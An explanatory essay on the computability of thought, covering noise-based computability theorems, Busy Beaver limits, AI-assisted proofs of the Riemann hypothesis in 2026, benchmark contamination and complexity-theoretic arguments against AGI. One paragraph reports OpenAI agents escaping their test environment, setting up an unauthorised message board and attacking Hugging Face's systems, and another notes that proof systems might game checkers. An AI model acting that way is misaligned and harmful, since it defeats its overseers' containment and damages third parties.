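Braverman and colleagues postulate that a system with memory s, however long it runs, can compute only what a Turing machine could compute with a memory of at most some fixed power of s. They call this the space-bounded Church-Turing thesis, because computer scientists call memory "space".

Digital computers show why unlimited time would not help. A computer with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 possible states. If its program has not stopped after that many steps, the computer must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore solvable for any machine with a known, finite memory.

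The thesis also fits well with quantum mechanics. Quantum computers are probably much faster on some problems, but an ordinary computer can simulate one using only about the square of the quantum computer's memory. It recalculates amplitudes as needed instead of storing them all, and this recalculation can take an enormous amount of time.

Braverman and colleagues separately claim that predicting such a system's long-run behaviour also takes little memory, which they call the simulation assertion. This is not true of every mathematically definable system. For example, a coin whose probability of landing heads is Ord's uncomputable number has zero memory, because it carries no information from one toss to the next, but no program can calculate its long-run proportion of heads to arbitrary accuracy. In *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, Braverman, Rojas and Schneider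 (2015) acknowledge that artificial constructions easily falsify the general claim, and defend it only for physically relevant systems.

### What the theorems prove

The theorems that support the thesis concern long-run statistics, the share of time a system eventually spends in each region. These can be predictable even when single events are not. Forecasters know roughly how often it rains in September, even though they can't tell us whether it will rain on a particular day next September. Without noise, even long-run statistics can be noncomputable. Stefano Galatolo, Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas constructed computable rules on an interval for which no program can calculate any of the possible long-run distributions.

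Noise removes this problem, as Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved. Their theorem covers any computable rule on a compact space (one that is bounded and includes its own edges) with finitely many dimensions. After each step, noise spreads the state evenly over a ball of radius ε. For almost every ε, however small, a program can calculate all the long-run distributions to any accuracy:

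1. The noise spreads each long-run distribution over at least a ball of radius ε, and different distributions occupy separate regions. A bounded space has room for only finitely many of them.
2. The program covers the space with small patches. It works out which patches the system can certainly move between and which it might, and uses smaller patches until the separate regions become clear.
3. Each region has just one long-run distribution. The program searches through candidates and discards those that one more step would change. The remaining candidates get closer and closer to the right one.

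The exceptions are certain noise levels at which the number of regions changes, where the program might never determine whether two regions are separate. The number of regions can only fall as the noise increases, so these levels are rare enough that a level chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

This method can be extremely slow. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs* gives a much more efficient one for smooth rules with Gaussian noise, provided that the rule is easy to compute. The program cuts the interval into pieces about ε long and describes the probabilities on each piece by the coefficients of a polynomial. Each step of the system then multiplies the list of coefficients by a fixed matrix. Because Gaussian noise can move the point from anywhere to anywhere in the interval, the effect of its starting position eventually fades, and the program can find the long-run distribution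 by raising the matrix to a high enough power.

That power can be around e^(1/ε²), which has more than 400,000 digits when ε is 0.001. Computing it by repeated squaring, the usual shortcut, would use too much memory. Braverman and colleagues instead find a much simpler polynomial that gives nearly the same result when applied to the matrix. The program's memory then grows only as a fixed power of log(1/ε) + log n, where n is the number of correct binary digits wanted. This proves the simulation assertion for this class of systems.

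### Noise does not make prediction easy

The same paper also shows, in the other direction, that predicting the statistics of noisy systems is as hard as doing any computation that fits in their memory. For any computation that fits in M bits, there is a smooth rule for moving a point on the unit interval that carries out the computation over and over, with noise small enough to leave a memory proportional to M. If the answer is yes, the point spends more than a third of its time in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise it spends almost none there.

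Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about whether a system will ever get from one point to another. This question is undecidable in general but decidable for robust systems, in which a point that is out of reach stays out of reach when small enough errors occur at each step. For a robust system, a program can find the answer by running two searches in parallel, one of which must succeed. The first follows the system and stops if it reaches the target. The second tries smaller and smaller errors and stops if it finds a size at which the target is still out of reach.

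If the errors a system tolerates do not shrink too quickly as the problem gets larger, a program can answer the question using polynomial memory. Blanc proved that the question is then as hard as any that can be answered with polynomial memory. Computer scientists widely believe that some of these problems take exponential time, so noise can turn an undecidable question into one that is decidable but intractable.

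### Systems that can grow without limit

Noncomputable behaviour can survive noise if a system's variables can grow without limit. In *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems*, Graça and Zhong (2023) study basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a system settles at a given resting point. They use a rule that simulates a universal Turing machine, representing each of its configurations by three whole numbers. Any error of up to a quarter shrinks at the next step, so the simulation stays correct and the basin stays noncomputable even if the rule changes slightly. But the whole numbers must grow without limit as the tape fills up. Graça and Zhong also prove that basins are computable for two-dimensional systems on a compact set if small changes to the equations never alter the system's overall pattern of behaviour.

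An ordinary computer also tolerates noise and would be a full Turing machine if engineers could keep adding memory forever. Neither example contradicts the space-bounded thesis, because a system with infinitely many states that remain distinguishable despite noise has infinite memory.

*Undecidable quantum storage* (Douglas and Mghirbi, 2026) describes a quantum memory made of a ring of sites that all follow the same fixed rule, with noise striking every qubit after every step. The paper defines a sequence of ranges of noise rates that approach zero. If the rate lies in the nth range, the noise makes the ring simulate program n. The ring erases its data if that program halts, but if the program runs forever, a large enough ring can store a qubit, and the storage time grows without limit as the ring gets larger. So no program can always determine from the noise rate whether storage time grows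 without limit.

In the higher-dimensional designs, the noise rate determines which program runs by setting the proportion of signals hit as they travel along rows of different lengths. For example, if noise hits each place with a probability of one in a thousand, it hits about 3% of rows with 31 places and 12% of rows with 127. The designs need enormous numbers of components and extremely low noise rates. More importantly, the undecidable question is about rings of every size, whereas a brain has a limited size.

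### Whether the theorems apply to brains

Brains do not exactly meet the theorems' conditions, because the theorems concern closed systems and a brain constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. This matters less than it might seem, because computers can also use outside memory, and if the senses delivered signals from a noncomputable process, a machine with the same sensors would receive them too. Maass and Orponen's theorem about noisy networks also covers networks that keep receiving inputs.

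The theorems' more important assumption is that the system's rule is computable. In Moore's particle, computable steps build up to noncomputable behaviour, and the theorems show that noise prevents this. They do not cover a law whose individual steps are noncomputable, which is what Penrose expects. *Robustness of non-computability* (2021) gives the simplest example of noncomputability that survives small disturbances to the input: a function that returns the same noncomputable number for every input.

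Noise would still limit what a bounded system could do with such a law. With noise of one in a million, the point on the interval has only about a million distinguishable positions. A large enough table of the probabilities of moving from each position to every other could closely reproduce the system's behaviour, and some program contains that table. The law could be noncomputable only because no single program can compute the table's entries to arbitrarily high accuracy, and a machine does not need unlimited accuracy to think as well as a person.

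A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so even if each carried just one bit, such a table would need about 2^(10^14) rows. Penrose could object to the table for the same reason he objected to Maudlin's stored list of answers, and argue that no program of practical size does what a brain does. But that is a claim about intractability, and a noncomputable law would not by itself establish it.

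Nielsen's *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* describes a noncomputable law in a very small system. An operation rotates a single particle's spin by an angle whose binary digits record which programs halt. An experimenter could work out more and more of the digits by repeating the operation and measuring the spin many times, but the slightest error in the rotation would make some of the digits wrong. Nielsen had no general proof but suspected that every such device with a finite-dimensional state space is equally fragile. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas conjecture something similar about finite-dimensional systems in general.

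A brain's large memory also makes the space-bounded thesis a poor guide to the resources a simulation would need. Storing 10^14 bits takes about 12.5 terabytes, or a few ordinary disks. But under the thesis, a simulation could need some fixed power of that number, and its square, 10^28 bits, is far more than all the storage ever built. The thesis also sets no practical limit on time. Predicting a brain's long-run statistics might take impossibly long, although a machine that only has to keep up with a brain would not need to predict them.

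### Detecting a noncomputable process

It would be hard to tell whether a brain or a device contained a noncomputable process, because any finite set of outputs could also have come from a program. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, consider how to test a sealed box that supposedly solves the halting problem. Testers could ask it about programs whose behaviour they already know. A wrong answer would refute the claim, but the tests could never prove it, however many the box passed.

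The box also could not always supply proofs that testers could check in a reasonable time. If every program that halts had a proof that it halts, with a length below some computable limit, an ordinary computer could solve the halting problem by searching all proofs up to that limit. No system of proofs covers every program that runs forever.

Testers can, however, check answers to some problems that are too hard for them to solve. Suppose the box reports that two drawings of dots joined by lines show different networks. The testers secretly choose one drawing at random, redraw it with the dots rearranged, and ask the box which one they chose. If both drawings showed the same network, the box could do no better than chance, and its probability of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Questioning a single box in this way works for exactly the problems that a Turing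 machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which do not include the halting problem.

Physicists have looked for noncomputability in quantum randomness. Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu (2009), in *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?*, compared strings of about four billion bits from quantum devices with strings from software and from the digits of π, and found some statistically significant differences. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, presented results from finite tests as evidence of noncomputability. Such differences can show that two sources have different statistics, but not that either is noncomputable, because the strings are finite. Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, ran a search with almost a thousand times the statistical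 power and still described verification as difficult.

Scientists accept many general laws on finite evidence, so the lack of a proof does not settle the matter. Nielsen suggests running many programs for a long time and comparing the results with a device's predictions. If the device had correctly identified every program that stopped, physicists might eventually propose as a law that it solves the halting problem. Ord argued in 2002 that real confidence would have to come from a physical theory that predicts the noncomputable output. Penrose takes a similar view of how physicists could establish that his missing law is noncomputable.

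### Limits on how fast anything can grow

In *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, Ord (2024) derives consequences of the physical Church-Turing thesis that can be stated without referring to computers. They involve the Busy Beaver function, BB(n), the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The sixth is greater than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

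If a lamp switched on and off ever more slowly, so that its nth pause lasted at least BB(n) seconds, we could use it to find out whether any given Turing machine halts, a problem that no Turing machine can solve. We would start an n-state machine at the beginning of the nth pause and run it at one step per second. If it was still running when the pause ended, it would never halt. If the physical thesis is true, no such lamp can exist, and no directly measurable quantity can grow faster than the Busy Beaver function.

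Similar reasoning gives other limits. A quantity that grows without limit cannot grow more slowly than the inverse of the Busy Beaver function, BB(n). This inverse reaches 5 only at n = 47,176,870. A quantity that keeps approaching a fixed value without reaching it cannot do so faster than 1/BB(n), or more slowly than 1 divided by the inverse. Ord suggests that these limits on convergence would apply to the average spin of all the particles a machine has emitted so far. Even if physical processes could solve the ordinary halting problem, a faster-growing version of the Busy Beaver function might set the limits instead.

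The lamp doesn't need unlimited speed or energy, and Ord points out that it would still work if it sometimes failed to switch, because that would only lengthen the pauses. But it would need unlimited memory. A closed, bounded system with the kind of noise in Braverman and colleagues' theorems settles into fixed long-run statistics, so its pauses cannot keep getting longer forever.

These limits are testable in principle, because the physical thesis forbids some behaviour that scientists could measure. Ord accepts, however, that in practice they are unlikely to constrain anything we expect to find or build. If the lamp's pauses matched the Busy Beaver function exactly, the fifth would last about a year and a half and the sixth would last many times the age of the universe. Observers would therefore have only five completed pauses, and countless computable formulas fit any five numbers.

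## Whether abilities said to be beyond machines have stayed beyond them

Nobody may ever detect a noncomputable process directly, but the sceptics' arguments have consequences that are easier to check. If people have something that digital machines lack, there should be tasks at which machines keep failing. Sceptics have named four abilities of this kind. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.)

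| Ability | What the sceptics said | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical insight | Penrose: mathematicians do not rely on "a knowably sound algorithm", and their understanding goes beyond computation | 1994 |
| Open-ended dialogue | Landgrebe and Smith: AI models cannot emulate the new contexts and shifting intentions that speakers create | 2021 |
| Coping with new situations | Landgrebe and Smith: machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" | 2026 |
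| Practical skill | Landgrebe and Smith: "no pertinent training data could ever be made available" | 2026 |

For any single mathematical truth, there is a program that prints it, so the Gödel argument does not show that any particular theorem is beyond every machine. But if success in mathematics depends on noncomputable understanding, we would expect machines to do worst on the hardest problems, a prediction that was severely tested in 2026.

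### The Riemann hypothesis

A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many prime numbers there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that would limit how wrong this estimate can be. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other values of s. The conjecture is that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from some easily found zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

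If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for x above 2,657 the logarithmic integral of x differs from the number of primes below x by less than (√x ln x)/(8π). For x equal to a trillion, that bound is about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,263, out of about 37.6 billion primes.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of the company's AI model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. They report that it did not prove the hypothesis, but did prove that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½, up from the previous best of about 42%. Anthropic called this result an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

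On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The proof is derived from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov built a function with a repeated zero at each of those points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m, so more repeats give a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, which had blocked the same approach to the original hypothesis.

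*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes in some detail who did what. Alpöge saw that two ideas from a simplified setting might combine, and led Claude to a similar situation in number theory. Their work suggested chaining theta lifts, constructions that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift would have the effect of one extra repeat. Claude then proposed using √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

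The steps Alpöge lists run from 6 October to 16 November. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Still, he says that he chose the problem and gave much of the direction, so the November proof is not an example of a machine working alone.

### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a small program called a kernel checks every step. Such a proof could still mislead people if it proved a subtly different statement, or relied on a hidden assumption or a bug in the kernel.

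*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked Alpöge's proof within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

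Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that six kernels also accepted and that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

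The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem, though people do not yet understand its proof well. Rubinstein is writing a readable account with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

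### What the proof shows about noncomputable thought

A very simple program could in principle have found this proof. It would list every string of symbols, shortest first, and run Lean's kernel on each until one was a proof of the hypothesis. Such a search would eventually find a proof of any statement that has a formal one, so a machine that finds a formal proof has not done anything that Penrose's argument rules out, and human thought could still be noncomputable.

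The search would be hopeless in practice. At 40 characters a line, the short version is about three million characters long, and with 100 possible symbols, the number of strings of that length has about six million digits. Mathematicians avoid this search by having good ideas about where to look, and Penrose attributes their understanding to noncomputable physics. Claude, which runs on ordinary digital hardware, also found a solution. This undercuts the claim that noncomputable thought is *needed* for mathematics at this level.

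It is hard to rule out that the crucial insight in this proof came from Alpöge, but in the August result the person made no mathematical choices. A sceptic could also argue that any insight Claude has is borrowed, because it learned from centuries of human mathematics. But human mathematicians learn from the same work, and borrowing alone does not explain how Claude reached a theorem that nobody had proved. Where machines' insight first came from also makes no difference to a forecast of what they can do.

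A better reply stays closer to Gödel. Penrose's argument is about seeing that a statement is true when one's present axioms cannot prove it. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, so it does not test whether a machine can recognise that a new axiom is true. Very little mathematics requires this ability, so the evidence rarely bears on Penrose's argument, but the argument also matters much less to a forecast.

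De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Millions of lines of Lean fall short of that standard. They have a point about what mathematicians want, and explaining a proof is part of a mathematician's job. But the Riemann hypothesis now has a proof in the usual sense of the word, after 167 years without one.

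### Other open problems

The August and November results might have been lucky, so the overall record matters. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Liu, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a released result. No human is named as an author. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that in eleven of the manuscripts OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed.

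The list is remarkable despite those errors. One machine-written manuscript, which has no computer-checked proof, argues that no program can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. It uses the same kind of reasoning that Lucas and Penrose thought would set people apart from machines.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A subspace is invariant under an operation if the operation never moves anything out of it. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports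 that an internal model found the argument and that proof checkers accepted a formal version. Unlike the Riemann proof, this one is short enough for a specialist to read in full.

### New theories and good questions

Other people doubted machines' mathematical ability without making claims about what is possible in principle. In July 2026, Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof because models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released its 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, with a Lean proof.

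Forecasters also largely failed to anticipate the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus still forecast 2035 just before the announcement, and Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

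Two of the doubts have held up better. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued that AI was good at searching and at recombining known ideas, but had not developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. Xie examined 38 of OpenAI's October families and found some devices that looked new, but no foundational theory comparable to the great theories of the last century. Often the model had applied an established method where nobody had thought to use it. The Riemann proof could contain a new theory, but nobody understands it well enough yet to say.

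Buzzard also called machines "abysmal" at asking questions, because theirs were boring, obviously true or obviously false. In a later test of what agents can do, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of them a field or a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, though they estimated that a full review would take months. They describe much of the output as incremental advances of the kind most scientists make. The agents evidently found questions worth some effort, though this is well short of posing the next Riemann hypothesis, which few mathematicians do.

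### Whether benchmark scores can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith think people credit machines with general ability largely because of benchmarks, which they consider unsound. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that models solve by changing a program's code so that it passes hidden tests. Leading models scored near 80%.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The benchmark and the software it came from were both public, so the answers had leaked into the training data, a problem known as contamination.

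Contamination inflates a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The audit covered only problems the model was failing, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems it found are about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

Landgrebe and Smith offer stronger evidence by comparing these results with those on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose designers used private code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so nobody knows how much of the drop is due to contamination.

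Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems elsewhere. Some commercial models could guess the wording of hidden wrong options in multiple-choice tests, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. Models that grade other models' answers tend to score longer ones higher. Landgrebe and Smith see all these problems as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school, for example, can raise its marks by drilling pupils on old exam papers without teaching them much else.

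The critique is largely right about benchmarks, but it does not apply to proofs of open problems, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had found. Whether a problem is really open does need checking. Liu mentions a supposedly open problem of Paul Erdős's that had appeared in a Chinese selection test in 2012, but nobody has found an earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Goodhart's law applies to proof checkers too. A system trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts might learn to prove a conveniently altered statement or to exploit a bug, so it matters that the volunteers compared the statements and used several independent checkers. Mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement in OpenAI's September proof captured the original problem, but for the Riemann hypothesis the statement to be proved was fixed in advance.

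Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar token sequences has therefore failed, because a new proof is a long token sequence absent from the training material. They would probably reply that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas their argument from complexity concerns an open world that keeps changing. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the prediction much narrower. They also accept that flawed benchmarks leave open whether machines have the abilities they test.

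### New situations and open-ended work

Software tasks provide a test closer to ordinary work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and had since reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

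METR used new and harder tasks for the latest figures, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain them. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that can be checked. This is a serious limitation here because Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about situations where nobody has defined success beforehand. METR did find that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

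Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason for such a gap is that when a program can mark the answers, developers can let a model attempt a problem millions of times and reinforce whatever works, but nobody can mark a business strategy or a eulogy that way. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

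This is the best current evidence for something like Landgrebe and Smith's view. It does not establish their conclusion, because the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can widen while performance on both improves. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The evidence would be much stronger if performance on open-ended tasks stopped improving while performance on checkable tasks kept rising.

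Machines have also coped with situations that nobody designed for them. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the internet. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board the agents had set up, and about 700 took part in an attack on the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. This was a serious security failure, but the agents also coordinated and improvised for days in circumstances that the test's designers had not intended. They were still working inside computers, the environment that suits them best.

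Landgrebe and Smith also cite failures in real use, saying that AI-generated code often ignores how the rest of a system works. They give outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example. In the same passage, they call language models very effective for software engineering when people carefully review the output. This describes a tool that is useful but unreliable, which is different from a machine that cannot handle anything new.

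### Conversation

Penrose predicted in 1996 that sensitive questioning would expose a machine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tried this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

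Five minutes of small talk is a weak test of what Landgrebe and Smith mean by dialogue. They have also criticised Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's comparisons of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such rankings reflect how persuasive a model is on typical questions, not how well it does in long exchanges with something at stake.

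Alpöge's work with Claude was an exchange of that kind. It went on for weeks, the aim shifted as they found what worked, and each built on the other's suggestions. In at least one demanding case, then, a model did follow the changing intentions that Landgrebe and Smith said in 2021 it could not emulate. A single conversation about number theory does not show that a machine could negotiate a divorce settlement or comfort a frightened child.

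### Physical skill

Machines have made less visible progress in the physical world than in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could supply data about unconscious skills, but people can demonstrate skills they cannot put into words. Robotics companies record people steering robot arms by remote control and train models on the recordings. The recordings capture images and movements but much less of what a human hand feels, so they are incomplete, though certainly relevant.

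In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* that a wheeled robot trained partly on such recordings could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Driving is also a practical skill, and it takes place among unpredictable strangers. By January 2025 Waymo's cars had travelled more than 50 million miles with no one at the wheel, and the company's researchers found that the cars had far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The cars drove only in areas Waymo had mapped, and could request advice from remote staff.

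Neither result comes close to the range of skills of a plumber, who may need to work by touch in a cramped space, or a nurse, who may need to lift a patient who suddenly resists. Both results are more than a year old. As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a failure is evidence about one model on one date, whereas later models add to what earlier ones could do. The 2025 results are therefore a minimum for what robots can do now. They count against the claim that no useful training data could exist, but they don't show how long machines will take to match the full range of human physical skill.

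## Limits that bind people and machines alike

A later model may pass a test that an earlier one failed, unless there is a proof that no machine could ever pass it. Several recent papers claim to have such proofs. But a limit can keep machines below people only if it doesn't also apply to people. We can check whether it does by repeating each argument with a person in place of the machine.

### Whether an algorithm can do anything new

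Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, define general machine capability as the ability to innovate in a way that "unlocks new and previously unknown functional capabilities" in a field. They argue that no algorithm can show a functional capability it did not have at the start. If so, an AI model could use, combine and rearrange the capabilities it has, but it could never be truly creative in science, art or sport.

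The argument depends on treating "new to the algorithm" and "new to the field" as the same thing. But a capability could be present in an algorithm from the beginning and still be unknown to everyone in the field. For example, a program that tries every string of symbols in Lean would eventually print every formal proof, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026. In that sense the proof was always in the program, but it was still new to mathematics when it was released.

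The claim also depends on what "already present" means. If the phrase covers everything a program will ever do with the inputs it receives, the claim is true of any system that follows fixed laws. If brains are such systems, Einstein's theories were present in the same sense in his brain at birth and in what he would later see and read. If the phrase covers only what the program can do on its first day, learning is a counterexample. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, learned Go only by playing against itself, and found opening sequences that no professional had known.

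Allowing combinations weakens the conclusion further. Every computer program combines a few basic instructions, and every formal proof combines a few rules of inference. To apply the limit to machines but not to people, Mappouras and Rossides would have to show that human creativity is not algorithmic, which they cannot do with a theorem about algorithms.

### Learning to behave like a person

A more serious argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a computation, but argue that training a machine to behave like a person is still intractable.

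They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect any number of perfect records of what people do in different situations. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves roughly as people do. The standard is very low. If ten behaviours are possible and people would show two of them, a random choice is right 20% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Formally,

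Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, Bₛ is the set of things people might do in that situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n², being right 20.0001% of the time is enough.

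The proof that Ingenia's task is intractable uses a different problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Somebody supplies examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. They promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as checking whether all the conditions in a long contract could hold at once.
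3. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it did better than chance, the perfect program would exist, and otherwise it would not.
4. A fast learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human only until somebody tests it rigorously. The 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* also criticises the habit of confusing AI artifacts with theories of cognition or with minds.

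Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a task in which the examples come from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate, including sources unrelated to people. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, which leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

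Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, or even to learn whether a picture is bright or dark on average. Yet neural networks learned to sort ImageNet photographs well in 2012. Similarly, checking contracts is hard in general, but a fast method always works if each condition involves only two facts.

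Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and speakers mostly follow grammar. Engineers can also choose a type of network that suits the structure of the data, as they did for images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible.

Results with text suggest that machines can feasibly learn much of human behaviour. A language model may have 50,000 tokens to choose from, so a random guess at the next token in a human-written passage would be right 0.002% of the time. Good models are right more than a third of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only one part of behaviour and that their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. But the theorem's standard for success is only slightly better than chance.

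People could not learn from an arbitrary source either. If a cipher with a secret key produced the labels, a child would still be guessing after a lifetime of studying examples. Children can learn to behave like the people around them because human behaviour is not arbitrary in this way, and because evolution gave them a useful head start. The theorem leaves open whether engineers can give machines an equally useful one.

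### A system that is never wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. This result seems to separate people from machines more directly. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if its users assume it is accurate. A system reasons at a human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

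The proof is related to the argument about halting. Suppose that a system, A, checks whether programs always stop. Somebody writes a program, G, that runs A on G itself. If A outputs "always stops", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A can't output "always stops", because that would be wrong. So G stops, and anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove this, although A can't output a verdict on G.

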